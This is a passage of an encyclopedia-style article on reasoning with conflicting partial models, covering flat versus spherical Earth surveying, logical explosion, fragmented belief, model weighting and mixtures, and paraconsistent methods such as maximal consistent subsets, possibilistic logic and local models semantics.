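# Reasoning with conflicting partial models

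## What a partial model is, and when two of them conflict

Reasoning with conflicting partial models means drawing conclusions from several descriptions of the same thing when the descriptions cannot all be true and no single accepted theory contains them. Nuclear physicists do this, as do climate scientists when they average the output of rival simulations. Philosophers of science argue over whether the practice is legitimate, logicians study how to stop a contradiction from undermining unrelated conclusions, and statisticians and computer scientists work out how much weight to give each model when models disagree.

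### Models that cover part of the world

A partial model is a structure (a set of equations, a map, a physical replica) that describes some aspect of the world and leaves out the rest or gets it wrong. Nearly every model is partial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, which has the shape of the real car but not its material. Even when a model is faithful, its results can be hard to translate to the real object. For example, engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship through water cannot multiply the resistance they measure by a hundred to get the resistance of the full-size ship.

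A model can leave things out without being false. For example, a model that gives only the positions of the planets over time omits their colour and temperature, but this doesn't make anything in it false. A model of an ice rink with frictionless ice does contain a falsehood, because real ice has a little friction. Many models both omit things and contain falsehoods. Two models that only omit things can't contradict each other, so they can be used together. If two models do contradict each other, at least one of them contains a falsehood.

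The scope of a partial model is the range of questions or conditions for which someone intends to use it. The frictionless rink model works for predicting where a puck will be after one metre, but not where it will stop. A global theory is one consistent account that answers every question the partial models answer. Local inference is deduction or calculation that uses only one model's assumptions.

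A weight is a number that sets how much a model counts in a combined answer. It need not be the probability that the model is true. The encyclopedia raises the puzzle of how someone who measures belief by probability can have a positive degree of belief in a model they know is strongly idealized. Someone who is certain that ice has friction should give the frictionless model a probability of zero, but may still rely on it heavily to predict the next metre of the puck's path.

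Logicians use the word "model" differently, for a structure that makes every sentence of some theory true. Such a structure cannot contradict itself, and two of them do not contradict each other merely by being different. A plane and a sphere, for example, conflict only when people use both to represent the same surface.

### Why contradictory models cannot share one list

Suppose a reasoner writes down everything that follows from one model, adds everything that follows from another, and treats the result as a single list of beliefs. If the models conflict, the list will contain some statement A and also its denial, not-A. Let B be any statement whatever. Classical logic then needs three lines to reach it:

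1. A. (It is on the list.)
2. A or B. (An "or" statement is true if either part is true.)
3. B. (Not-A is also on the list, which rules out the first part of line 2 and leaves the second.)

If A is "the Earth's surface is flat" and B is "Lake Geneva is empty", the merged list proves that the lake is empty. The same lines with "Lake Geneva is not empty" in place of B prove the opposite. A contradiction entails every statement, a rule logicians call explosion. The rule also follows more directly from the usual account of validity, on which an inference is valid if no possible situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. No situation makes A and not-A true together, so none can make them true while B is false.

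The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument for explosion to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician, and notes that it is now named after the modern logician C. I. Lewis. Nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed explosion, and it became standard only towards the end of the nineteenth century, when logic became mathematical. Some later logicians have built formal systems that block it.

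Deleting the offending statement works when a contradiction is a slip. But a contradiction can also emerge only after several steps of deduction, and the same entry, discussing databases that take in conflicting information from several sources, points out that no algorithm can detect every logical falsehood. Deletion also removes the support for useful conclusions. A surveyor who strikes "the ground is flat" from the list loses all the plane trigonometry that rested on it, including the quickest way to lay out a building plot.

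People who own both a street map and a globe already keep the two sets of assumptions apart and calculate with one at a time, so they don't conclude that Lake Geneva is empty.

### A flat map and a spherical Earth

Surveyors have divided their work in this way. Plane surveying treats the Earth's surface as flat, while geodetic surveying takes its size and shape into account. The textbook chapter *Plane Surveying* explains that under the flat assumption, lines are straight, plumb lines are parallel, and the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. On a sphere, plumb lines meet at the centre and the angles of a triangle always add up to more than 180 degrees. For example, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles.

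Each of these is a theorem that holds exactly in its own model. Measuring the ground could not overturn either theorem, but it can test how well the plane or the sphere fits the ground.

The size of the disagreement is easy to work out. Lay a flat plane against a sphere of radius R so that it touches at the surveyor's feet. A point on the sphere at horizontal distance d lies at some depth h below the plane, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

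(R − h)² + d² = R², hence d² = 2Rh − h².

As long as h is small beside R, the last term hardly matters, and the fall is

h ≈ d² / 2R.

With a radius of 6,371 km, the fall at 1 km is 0.0785 m. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, gives the same figure in its lesson on levelling. The fall grows with the square of the distance, so it is a hundred times as large at ten times the distance. The excess in a triangle's angles grows in the same way, because it is proportional to the triangle's area.

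| Distance, or side of an equal-sided triangle | Fall below the tangent plane | Angle sum in excess of 180° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 7.85 cm | 0.002 seconds of arc |
| 10 km | 7.85 m | 0.2 seconds of arc |
| 100 km | 785 m | 22 seconds of arc |
| 1,000 km | about 78 km | 0.6 degrees |

The surveying text *Curvature and Refraction* sets no fixed distance at which the flat model stops being usable, and leaves the choice largely to the purpose of the survey. It gives the flat model's error in height as 0.006 feet (under 2 mm) over a sight of 500 feet and about 0.6 feet (18 cm) over 5,000 feet. An error of 18 cm doesn't matter to a hiker but could ruin a canal. The spherical model doesn't fully account for the reading either, because air bends the line of sight back down by roughly a seventh of the curvature error, and that correction comes from optics.

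People sometimes use the flat model over too large an area. *Consequences of Ignoring the Curvature of the Earth in Nineteenth-Century Large Surveys* (2024) examines the survey of a Texas railway company's land reserve, which extended beyond the horizon. The surveyors made no allowance for curvature, although surveyors of the federal public lands did. On a sphere the size of the Earth, if two lines start eighty miles apart at about the latitude of northern Texas and run due north for eighty miles, they end roughly a mile closer together. On a plane they would stay parallel, so a grid of equal squares drawn on paper cannot fit the ground.

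In *The Relativity of Wrong*, Asimov (1989) used the same two models to argue that wrongness comes in degrees. A flat Earth has zero curvature, while a spherical one curves about 8 inches to the mile, and Asimov thought the flat model lasted so long because this difference is so small. The flat model fails for large maps and long ocean voyages. The spherical model is also wrong, because the Earth bulges at the equator, but the diameter there is only 44 km, or a third of one per cent, longer than from pole to pole. The sphere is therefore also a partial model, with a far wider scope than the flat one.

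### When the better model explains the worse one, and when none does

The flat map and the sphere are an easy case because the spherical model's formula for the fall lets us calculate the flat model's scope rather than find it by trial and error. Solved for distance, the formula is d ≈ √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius and h is the acceptable error in height. A surveyor who can accept an error of 1 cm can treat the ground as flat out to about 360 m, or about 3.6 km if the acceptable error is 1 m.

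Philosophers have tried to say in general when a false model is safe in this way. One condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Ronald Laymon, is that as a real system gets closer to the idealized one, its behaviour must get closer too. A flat model of the Earth meets this condition for lengths and angles as the plot shrinks. It fails when the question is whether a traveller who keeps going straight will return home, because the traveller returns on a sphere of any radius but never on a plane. A model's scope therefore has to specify kinds of question as well as distances.

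Philosophers also disagree about how much a better theory must do to justify a model. "De-idealization" means removing a model's false assumptions, often one at a time, to check that its results still hold. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) argue that philosophers' standard account of this process is itself too idealized, and that physicists justify their models by looser comparisons with more realistic theory. If they are right, the easy case is more common than a strict reading of the standard account would suggest.

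A conflict between two models is harder to handle when no known model contains both. General relativity describes gravity and the large-scale universe, quantum theory describes subatomic particles, and physicists have no accepted theory that includes the two. They can estimate roughly where the theories must clash, but unlike the surveyor, they cannot derive the limits of each from a better model. Asimov's remark that theories are "not so much wrong as incomplete" suits this pair less well than it suits a sequence in which each model refines the one before, because neither theory refines the other.

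Physicists describe the atomic nucleus with many incompatible models. They also have a global theory that most of them believe is correct, but they cannot easily calculate with it for the nucleus, so it gives them little help in finding each model's scope. They have to rely instead on where each model has worked so far. This is evidence of the model's scope, but it is weaker than a derivation from the theory because it covers only conditions like those already tried.

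### Three kinds of conflict

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* calls two models inconsistent when they have the same target and ascribe incompatible properties to it. Models of the same target can therefore differ without being inconsistent. For example, a CT scan uses X-rays to show a brain's structure, and a PET scan uses gamma rays to show its activity. The images look very different, but a brain can have that structure and that activity at once, so a doctor may believe both scans.

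Some apparent conflicts disappear when the statements include their conditions. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Anjan Chakravartty makes an argument of this kind. Salt dissolves in water, and sometimes it does not, for instance when the water is already saturated. These statements are consistent because salt has a lasting disposition to dissolve, and the conditions determine whether it does. The argument works for salt but less well for the Earth, whose shape does not change with the size of the plot being surveyed. A surveyor can truly say that the flat model's error is small over 100 metres, which justifies using its predictions at that scale, but the assumption of flatness is still false. Chakravartty (2010) observes in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation* that philosophers widely recognize inconsistent models in science but agree little about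 what follows from them.

Where the conflict is real, it takes one of three forms, and they call for different treatment.

Two models can make contradictory assumptions and still give the same predictions. Newton held that space itself is at rest. One model might put the centre of the solar system at rest in that space, while another has the whole system drifting through it at a constant speed. Newton's laws predict the same orbits, eclipses and tides in both, so no observation of those motions can favour either model, and averaging their predictions changes nothing. The disagreement matters only if someone uses the assumption about drift as a premise elsewhere. The flat and spherical models of the Earth come close to this over a garden, where their predictions differ by less than anyone would measure.

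The spherical and flat models of the Earth make contradictory predictions about ships. A ship sailing away over a sphere disappears hull first, while on a plane it would only shrink. In about 350 BC, Aristotle argued for the sphere from two other observations. The Earth casts a round shadow on the Moon during an eclipse, and some stars drop out of sight as a traveller goes north or south. Evidence can settle this kind of conflict, but less cleanly when the predictions are probabilities. If one forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain and another gives 70 per cent, a dry day refutes neither of them, and only a long record will show which forecaster is more accurate.

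Two models may use *different vocabularies*, so that their sentences cannot be compared directly. Past sciences often used different technical terms from present ones, or the same terms with different meanings. Astronomers before Copernicus counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, because they wander against the fixed stars, and did not count the Earth. "The Earth is a planet" and "the Earth is not a planet" therefore look like A and not-A, but they use "planet" in two senses. The real disagreement is about whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and it appears only after translation. Two models that share almost no terms may also be incompatible, even though no sentence of one denies a sentence of the other. This kind of conflict is harder to spot because a search for matching contradictions will find nothing.

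### What the reasoner has to do

Someone who uses several partial models has to draw inferences within each one, pass results between them, and combine their answers.

Local inference is reasoning inside one model, and it may use a premise from another model only when a rule permits it. A bridge rule states which conclusions of one model may serve as premises in another. For example, a local surveyor can give the measured length of a boundary to a colleague who is fitting the plot into a national network on a curved Earth, because the length is accurate enough for that use. The colleague cannot use the local model's claim that the plumb lines at both ends of the boundary are parallel.

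When two models give different answers to the same question, we need to combine their answers. For a distance of 1,000 km this is trivial, because the spherical model of the Earth gets all the weight. When two weather models have similar records, neither should get all the weight, so the forecaster has to choose a weight for each and justify it.

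## Arguments for and against keeping beliefs in separate models

People sometimes use models they know conflict, as a surveyor does with a flat map and a globe, but they also hold conflicting beliefs without noticing. Fragmentation is the view that a person's beliefs are divided into separate sets, each of which is consistent but need not agree with the others. Philosophers developed it to explain ordinary behaviour, but it also bears on whether we should deliberately keep conflicting models apart or merge them as soon as we notice the conflict.

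### Lewis's street and railway

The philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his own beliefs in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. A line within 20 degrees of east–west and a line within 20 degrees of north–south are at least 50 degrees apart, so the three beliefs can't all be true.

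Lewis did not go on to believe everything, as explosion would have allowed. He explained that his beliefs about the street and the railway belonged to different fragments, while the belief that they were parallel belonged to both. He relied on different fragments in different situations. On his account, a statement is true according to someone's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. Each of his three beliefs meets this condition, but their conjunction does not, because no fragment contains all three. He was inclined to allow all of classical logic within a fragment. The contradiction does no harm as long as nobody draws a conclusion from premises in different fragments.

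He also mentions a stricter test, which counts something as believed only if every fragment agrees on it. By that test, he believed that the street and the railway were parallel but had no belief about which way either ran. The test would have excluded his mistakes about direction, since he later decided that both run northeast–southwest. But fragments can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee truth.

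Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues against the view that Lewis had a single body of beliefs with a contradiction in it by imagining how he would have behaved. If asked which way north was, Lewis would have pointed across the street when he was on Nassau Street and along the track when he was on the train. In each place he would have acted like someone with an ordinary map, whereas it's hard to say how someone with one impossible map would act.

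### Information that is available for one task only

Bodies of information can also be separate without contradicting each other. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare a phone book with a reverse phone book, which lists the same entries in order of number. Both books contain the same information, but only the reverse phone book lets a reader quickly find out who has a given number.

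Human memory has the same limitation. In an example from Elga and Rayo, Jack can say at once that his neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but he can't produce her name when asked who lives in 23-H. They describe such a person with an "access table", in which each row lists a situation and the information the person can use in it. In their preferred version, each row has its own set of probabilities, and the person acts on the row that fits the situation.

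A full description of the situation has to specify the kind of task, not just the time or place. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker described a shrewd chess player who cannot explain what he is doing. In Egan's version, the player wins his own game while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about theirs. Different bodies of beliefs guide his moves and his advice at the same moment.

Egan also describes a friend whose television went off in a power cut and who went upstairs to check email on a desktop computer, despite knowing that the computer needed electricity. This case and Jack's show that people can have information without being able to use it everywhere, but they give little support for separation, because Jack and the friend would both have been better off with the information available for every task. An argument for deliberate separation needs examples in which letting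 the information spread would do harm.

### Is fragmentation only a defect?

Lewis himself wrote of his fragmentation being "healed", and his beliefs about Princeton improved when it was. This suggests the objection that a divided mind is faulty, and that the right response to conflicting models is to repair them.

Egan's reply, first made in *Seeing and believing* (2008), is that dividing beliefs can limit the damage when some of them come from an unreliable source. For example, a driver on a hot road sees what looks like water. If the belief that the road is wet joined all the driver's other beliefs, the driver could go on to draw conclusions about the weather and the state of the rivers. If the belief stays in a separate fragment, it may make the driver brake but will do little else. Division can therefore confine the errors from a false belief to one fragment, instead of letting them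 occur wherever the belief matters.

This reply compares a divided mind with a unified one that has already made a mistake. A unified reasoner who could wait and check the road before believing anything would not need the barrier. Elga and Rayo therefore summarize the argument as one about creatures whose imperfect senses produce beliefs immediately.

The argument is stronger for partial models than for perception. A driver might learn to distrust mirages, but a surveyor can't do plane trigonometry without the false assumption that the ground is flat. The surveyor can benefit from the model only by using that assumption and restricting where its consequences are applied.

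Egan adds that attention is limited. Someone driving around Baltimore doesn't need everything they know about the streets of New Brunswick. He doesn't claim that fragmentation is always rational, and he points out a drawback. Philosophers have detailed theories of how a unified body of beliefs should change in response to evidence, but little to say about which fragments a new piece of evidence should change. If all new evidence were added to every fragment, the fragments would grow more alike, and the separation would tend to disappear.

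### Two challenges to fragmentation

Some philosophers doubt that fragments exist. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, notes that whether a person recalls something depends on cues, such as the first letters of a name, and that different cues can bring back different memories from the same memory system. Fragments therefore don't match any division that psychologists have found. He also argues that the theory explains nothing. It predicts that people will act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active, but a fragment being "active" only means that its beliefs are guiding what people do, so the prediction is circular.

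Elga and Rayo answer part of this by making no claim about how the brain stores anything. They want access tables to describe behaviour using a few broad situations, and they accept that a table with a separate row for every action would explain nothing. So the theory is useful to the extent that a short table predicts a lot of a person's behaviour, which has to be checked for each person.

Norby's objection is much weaker against the deliberate use of models. A surveyor can state the scope of the flat model before starting work, in a rule that someone can follow or break, such as "use the flat model for plots under 300 metres". Norby also objects that fragmentation cannot distinguish believing something from accepting it for a purpose, as when we go along with a friend's remark about "the man with the gold tooth" although we know the tooth isn't gold. This is a serious problem for a theory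 of belief, but a surveyor needs only acceptance for a purpose, since nobody has to believe that the Earth is flat to calculate as if it were.

In *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, Johnston (2022) accepts that beliefs come in subsystems but rejects the ban on mixing them. She argues that it can be rational to use two inconsistent subsystems in a single episode of reasoning. One of her examples, taken from Berislav Marušić, is a smoker who has resolved to quit for the fourth time. The smoker's record is evidence that the attempt will fail, but the smoker also decides whether it does. A smoker who considers only the record risks losing the sense of being in control, while one who ignores it risks overconfidence and may fail to use the help available.

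The smoker needs both points of view but doesn't need to move freely between them. The record can justify throwing out the ashtrays without adding the premise "I will smoke again" to the rest of the plan. A bridge rule allows this limited exchange. Johnston's example therefore counts against Lewis's complete ban, but not against keeping the models separate and controlling what passes between them.

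### Ngo's case for judging whole models

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a different argument for reasoning with models in 2024. He criticised Bayesian epistemology, which holds that an ideal reasoner gives every statement a probability of being true and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. This assumes that each statement is either true or false, but Ngo objected that many are only roughly true. For example, "There is a shop 500 metres from my house" may be accurate enough for someone who wants to buy milk but not for someone measuring the exact distance.

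Rough truth causes trouble when we reason with it:

1. The Earth is a sphere. (Mostly true.)
2. Every point on the surface of a sphere is equally far from its centre. (Exactly true.)
3. Every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from the Earth's centre. (It follows from 1 and 2.)

The conclusion implies that there are no mountains. It also leaves out the bulge at the equator.

Ngo's solution is to separate claims made inside a model from claims about how well the model fits the world. Inside the spherical model, line 3 is exactly true. The model's fit is a matter of degree, and we should judge it for the model as a whole. The spherical model is closer to the truth than the flat one, and it is good for astronomy but useless for deciding where to ski. On this view, Bayesian reasoning is a special case that works when someone has already written down all the hypotheses and only one of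 them is exactly true. It is little help in constructing a theory that nobody has yet, such as one that unites general relativity and quantum theory.

The weak point is the idea that models have degrees of truth. In *Frames in context*, Ngo admits that it is very hard to say what makes one frame truer than another, where a "frame" is a broad kind of model that can include values as well as predictions. The essay describes an economist and an environmentalist who disagree about climate policy. The economist may forecast the effects of many policies better, while the environmentalist makes a few large predictions and considers most of the economist's numbers irrelevant. They address few of the same questions, so counting correct answers won't show whose model is truer.

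### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth, another AI researcher, agreed that people should think in large models but saw no reason to give up probability. He thought the claim about the shop should be given an error in metres rather than a degree of truth. Where words are ambiguous, a Bayesian can treat their meaning as a latent variable, a quantity that isn't observed directly but helps explain the observations. The speaker's words and the rest of the conversation are then evidence about what the speaker means.

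Ngo replied that sometimes there is nothing to find out. Suppose a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years, but has never considered a future in which people have genetically engineered themselves into another species. There may be no fact about whether the friend meant to count that as extinction. Wentworth answered that a latent variable can remain uncertain even when we know every physical fact. In the standard statistical model of a gas, for example, knowing the speed of every particle still leaves a little uncertainty about the temperature, because slightly different temperatures could have produced the same speeds.

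Ngo later argued that vagueness differs from uncertainty because only uncertainty obeys the laws of probability. Suppose someone expresses the vagueness of "the Earth is a sphere" by giving it a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and treats line 2 as certain. Line 3 follows from the other two, so its probability must be at least 0.8, even though it is plainly false.

The arithmetic is correct, but a Bayesian can avoid the result by keeping to one meaning of "sphere". If the word means a perfect sphere, line 1 is false and should have a probability close to zero. If it means a surface whose points are all the same distance from the centre to within half a per cent, line 1 is true, and so is line 3 with the same allowance for error. Line 3 seems absurd only if the reader switches to the strict meaning after using the loose one to give line 1 a high probability.

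Ngo is still right that the allowance doesn't carry over to every conclusion. A surface can stay within half a per cent of a perfect sphere and have cliffs all over it. The loose meaning supports conclusions about distance from the centre but not about slopes, so a skier can't use the model to judge how steep a hill is. A Bayesian who reasons with approximate models therefore needs to record each model's scope, meaning the conclusions it supports.

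Ngo has since said that most formal accounts of fuzzy truth seem to be of little use, and that he regrets opening with the subject because his main point was that we should reason in models. Wentworth's reply doesn't refute that point, but without a definition of degrees of truth, it provides no way to decide how much weight to give each model. Wentworth shows that a Bayesian model can accommodate vague language, though he grants that Bayesian theory itself offers almost no guidance on how to build such a model.

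### When a weighted mixture is already a global theory

A more basic objection to keeping separate models is that a reasoner who gives each model a weight and averages their answers ends up with a single set of probabilities. The reasoner then has a global theory, and the separate models are only the means of calculating it.

For some reasoners this is correct. Suppose there are n models, and each gives a probability to every event in question. Write Pᵢ(A) for the probability that model i gives to event A, and wᵢ for that model's weight, where the weights are fixed, none is negative and they add up to 1. The mixture is

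P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A).

If every Pᵢ obeys the laws of probability, so does P.

One weather model gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day and another gives 70 per cent, and both treat each day as independent of the last. An equally weighted mixture of the two gives a 50 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 29 per cent chance of rain on both of the next two days (half of 0.09 plus half of 0.49). If it rains tomorrow, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, and the chance of rain on the second day rises to 58 per cent. Dividing the mixture's 0.29 by its 0.5 gives the same answer without referring to the separate models.

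If the weights are probabilities that each model is true, this reasoner believes that exactly one of the two models is right and doesn't know which. That is a single belief rather than two conflicting ones, so the objection succeeds, though it may still be convenient to calculate with each model separately.

*Frames in context* denies that reasoners are usually in this position, because frames can overlap and needn't cover every question. A commenter replied that if frames are no different from hypotheses, we can "just integrate over" them, that is, take a weighted average as above. Overlap alone does little to prevent this. "The Earth is round" and "the Earth is bigger than the Moon" can both be true, so their probabilities needn't add up to 1, but we can list the four combinations of true and false and assign probabilities to those instead. The list can get long, since ten overlapping claims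 have up to 1,024 combinations.

Missing probabilities are a bigger obstacle, because the formula for P(A) needs a probability from every model. If one weather model covers only rain, another covers rain and wind, and the reasoner averages whatever probabilities are available, the probability of wind comes from the second model alone.

| | Rain | Rain and wind together |
|---|---|---|
| First model (weight ½) | 0.2 | no answer |
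| Second model (weight ½) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average of the available answers | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The averages make rain with wind more likely than rain, which is impossible, so they don't come from any single set of probabilities. They can also cost money. Someone who treats them as fair prices will sell for 50p a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and buy for 60p a ticket that pays £1 if there is rain and wind. They then lose £1.10 if it rains without wind and 10p otherwise.

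The reasoner can repair this by filling in the missing answer. In the second model, three-quarters of the chance of rain comes with wind. Applying that proportion to the first model gives it a 0.15 chance of rain with wind, and the average becomes 0.375, below 0.5. But the first model contains nothing about wind, so borrowing the proportion from the second requires a bridge rule. The mixture becomes a global theory only after someone chooses that rule, and a different rule would have produced a different theory. Learning theorists have also studied ways to combine forecasters that answer only some questions, without filling in the missing answers.

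The objection also has a problem when weights measure usefulness. Neither the flat nor the spherical model of the Earth is exactly true, so their probabilities of being true could not add up to 1, although weights for usefulness can. If those weights stay the same for every question and the models are complete, the formula still produces one consistent set of probabilities, but a surveyor has no reason to believe that those probabilities describe the Earth.

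The weights usually change from one question to the next. The surveyor gives the flat model all the weight for a garden and none for an ocean. Someone using an access table likewise picks the row that fits the situation instead of averaging the rows. Holden Karnofsky's "cluster thinking", an approach to decisions that limits the influence of any one model, also departs from a fixed average. When the weights change, the answers may not fit together, even if each is good enough for its purpose, just as the flat plots of the Texas land survey could not form a single flat grid.

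A reasoner can avoid the losing bets above without a global theory, by noticing that rain with wind can't be likelier than rain and correcting those two numbers. A defender of the objection can argue from these bets that a sensible reasoner must make the answers fit together, and so must have a global theory in the end. Consistent answers to any finite list of questions do fit at least one complete set of probabilities, but they usually fit many, and the reasoner needn't know or choose any of them.

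## Logical systems that reason strictly inside each model

A reasoner without a global theory still needs exact rules about which premises to use together. Some logicians start with a single contradictory list of premises and reason from its consistent parts. Others put the premises in separate compartments and control what passes between them.

### Consistent parts of a contradictory list

Suppose someone believes that the heating is on (p), that if the heating is on, the radiator is warm (if p then q), and that the radiator is not warm (not-q). Any two of these premises are consistent, but the first two entail q, which contradicts the third.

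In 1970, Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed reasoning from the maximal consistent subsets of a list like this. Such a subset contains no contradiction, but adding any other premise from the list would create one. Borg (2018), in *Equipping sequent-based argumentation with defeasible assumptions*, uses premises of exactly this form, which have three maximal consistent subsets:

| Maximal consistent subset | Heating | Radiator |
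|---|---|---|
| p, "if p then q" | on | warm |
| p, not-q | on | cold |
| "if p then q", not-q | off | cold |

A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows from every subset. This includes "p or not-q", because each subset contains p or not-q. In the example, it means that the heating is on or the radiator is cold. Borg writes that only tautologies, which are true whatever the facts, follow from all three subsets. This is a slip, because "p or not-q" would be false if the heating were off and the radiator warm. The cautious reasoner can rule out that combination but cannot tell whether the heating is on.

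A bold reasoner accepts whatever follows from at least one subset, which here includes p, not-p, q and not-q. These contradictions don't lead to explosion as long as the reasoner never combines conclusions from different subsets. Lewis's test for what someone believes is bold in this sense. His stricter test is cautious, since it requires every fragment to agree.

Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (1993), in *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases*, propose a middle course in which a reasoner accepts a statement if some consistent set of premises supports it and none supports its denial. Suppose two colleagues disagree about whether Ann is at the office. If she is there, her computer is on, and if she isn't, her bicycle is in her garage. A cautious reasoner concludes only that the computer is on or the bicycle is in the garage. A reasoner following the middle course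 accepts both statements, since no consistent set of premises supports the denial of either.

It does not accept their conjunction, because one statement depends on Ann being at the office and the other on her being away. Benferhat and colleagues also show that a set of conclusions can be inconsistent even when no two of them contradict each other. They therefore recommend that a system give the supporting argument with every answer, so the user can judge which answers to accept together.

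The conclusions of all these methods depend on how someone divides the information into premises. Suppose the person at home writes p and not-q as one premise, "the heating is on and the radiator is cold". The list now has two premises that contradict each other, so each forms a maximal consistent subset by itself. "P or not-q" no longer follows from both subsets, because "if p then q" alone allows the heating to be off and the radiator warm. Similarly, someone who enters a whole scientific model as one premise must keep or reject all of it, including the assumptions that conflict with nothing.

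### Ranking the premises

Reasoners can often do better by ranking the premises. Suppose the person has just touched the radiator, is fairly sure of the rule about the heating, and only vaguely remembers turning the heating on. The ranking is then not-q, "if p then q", p. Starting at the top, the person keeps each premise that is consistent with those already kept. This keeps not-q and "if p then q" and drops p. The two kept premises entail not-p, so the person concludes the heating is off.

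If the rule were the weakest premise, the person would drop it and conclude that the heating is on and the radiator is cold, perhaps because its valve is closed. The ranking, which has to come from outside the logic, therefore determines the conclusion. Batens (2001) quotes Rescher as saying that logic can reveal an ambiguity, but that resolving it is "inevitably an extralogical matter".

When several premises share a rank, there may be more than one way to keep as many as possible. A method that Benferhat and colleagues credit to Brewka builds every such "preferred" subset of the premises and accepts what follows from every one of them.

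### The drowning problem

Possibilistic logic uses a ranking more crudely. It sorts the premises into layers by how certain they are. The reasoner accepts whole layers from the top down, stops before the first layer that would create a contradiction, and discards that layer and everything below it. Benferhat and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example about a penguin, here named Tweety:

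1. Tweety is a penguin.
2. Penguins are birds. Penguins do not fly.
3. Birds fly. Birds have wings.

The top two layers are consistent and entail that Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly. Adding the third would also entail that Tweety flies, so the reasoner discards that layer. This removes "birds have wings" too, so the reasoner can no longer conclude that Tweety has wings. This is known as the drowning problem, in which a reasoner discards premises unrelated to a conflict because they rank no higher than a premise involved in it.

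One repair is to put back every premise that belongs to no minimal conflict. A minimal conflict is a contradictory set of premises that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. The only one in the example consists of "Tweety is a penguin", "penguins are birds", "penguins do not fly" and "birds fly". "Birds have wings" is not in it, so the reasoner puts that premise back and can again conclude that Tweety has wings.

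The repair doesn't restore everything it should. Suppose a fourth layer contains "Tweety hatched in May" and a fifth contains "Tweety did not hatch in May". Possibilistic logic discards both, and the repair restores neither because they conflict with each other. Brewka's method continues past the conflict over flying, keeps "birds have wings", and drops only the lower-ranked of the two statements about May.

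### Separate contexts and bridge rules

A ranked list still puts every premise in one language, in which each word must keep one meaning. *Local Models Semantics, or contextual reasoning = locality + compatibility* (Ghidini and Giunchiglia, 2001) starts from separate contexts instead. Its principle of locality is that reasoning uses only part of what is available, called a context. Its principle of compatibility is that the reasoning in different contexts must fit together to some extent.

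Each context has its own language, and its statements are true or false in its own "local models", the situations that its language can describe. Multi-context systems, which Giunchiglia also helped develop, express the links between contexts as bridge rules.

*What is Local Models Semantics?* (Ghidini and Giunchiglia, 2002) explains the idea with a "magic box". The box has two rows of three sectors, and two of the sectors contain a ball. Mr Pink looks at the long side and sees left, centre and right positions. Mr Blue looks at the short side and sees only left and right. Neither can judge depth, so two balls in the same line of sight look like one. The glass is coloured, so the balls look pink to Mr Pink and blue to Mr Blue.

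If all the statements were put on a single list, "the balls are pink" and "the balls are blue" would conflict, and "there is a ball on the left" would be ambiguous. Local models semantics avoids both problems by labelling each statement with its context. Mr Blue's "left" is a different term from Mr Pink's, and Mr Blue's language has no word for the centre.

Two bridge rules connect the views:

- If Mr Blue sees only one ball, Mr Pink sees two.
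- If Mr Pink sees only one ball, Mr Blue sees two.

The bridge rules hold because one ball can't hide another in a different sector from both directions. Mr Blue has three possible views (left, right, or both) and Mr Pink has six (one ball in any of three positions, or two balls in any of three pairs of positions), which makes 18 combinations. The rules exclude the six in which each man sees only one ball, leaving 12.

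Information from one context can now support a conclusion in the other. Suppose Mr Blue sees a ball on the left and none on the right, and we also know that Mr Pink sees nothing in the centre. Mr Blue's view leaves three possibilities for where Mr Pink sees balls: left and centre, left and right, or centre and right. Only "left and right" has an empty centre, so the two facts together show that Mr Pink sees balls on the left and right, which neither fact shows alone.

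A context can also leave questions open. In another version of the example, a wall lets Mr Pink see only the left position. If he sees no ball there, his context contains three local models: a ball only in the centre, only on the right, or in both places. "There is a ball in the centre" is true in two of these models and false in the third, so his context doesn't settle it.

We could derive both views from a description of the whole box, but Ghidini and Giunchiglia reply that people often have only the views, as when they connect databases that different organizations developed independently. The views may not be enough to reconstruct the whole, because there are 15 ways to put two balls in six sectors but only 12 permitted pairs of views. For example, if both men see one ball on the left and another on the right, the balls may lie on either of two diagonals, and combining the views won't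 show which. If the rules forbid diagonals, nine arrangements remain and each produces a different pair of views, so the men can always work out where the balls are.

The magic box is an easy case because both views are of a single consistent arrangement. When models really conflict, a bridge rule may add a statement that contradicts what a context already contains. Local models semantics allows one context to become inconsistent while the others stay consistent. Every statement in that context's language then follows within it, but this explosion doesn't automatically spread to the others.

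Bridge rules can still pass some consequences of an inconsistency from one context to another, so separating the contexts gives only partial protection. Suppose the box example were changed so that Mr Blue's context could become inconsistent. An inconsistent context would entail everything he can express, including that he sees only one ball. The bridge rule would then require Mr Pink to see two balls, whatever was in the box.

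### Chunk and permeate

In *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I*, Brown and Priest (2004) developed a method for reasoning that uses contradictory assumptions at different stages. They divide the information into chunks and let a limited amount pass, or "permeate", from one chunk to another. They applied the method to the early calculus.

The derivative of x² is the rate at which x² grows as x grows. Early users of the calculus found it by increasing x by a tiny amount h and dividing the growth in x² by h:

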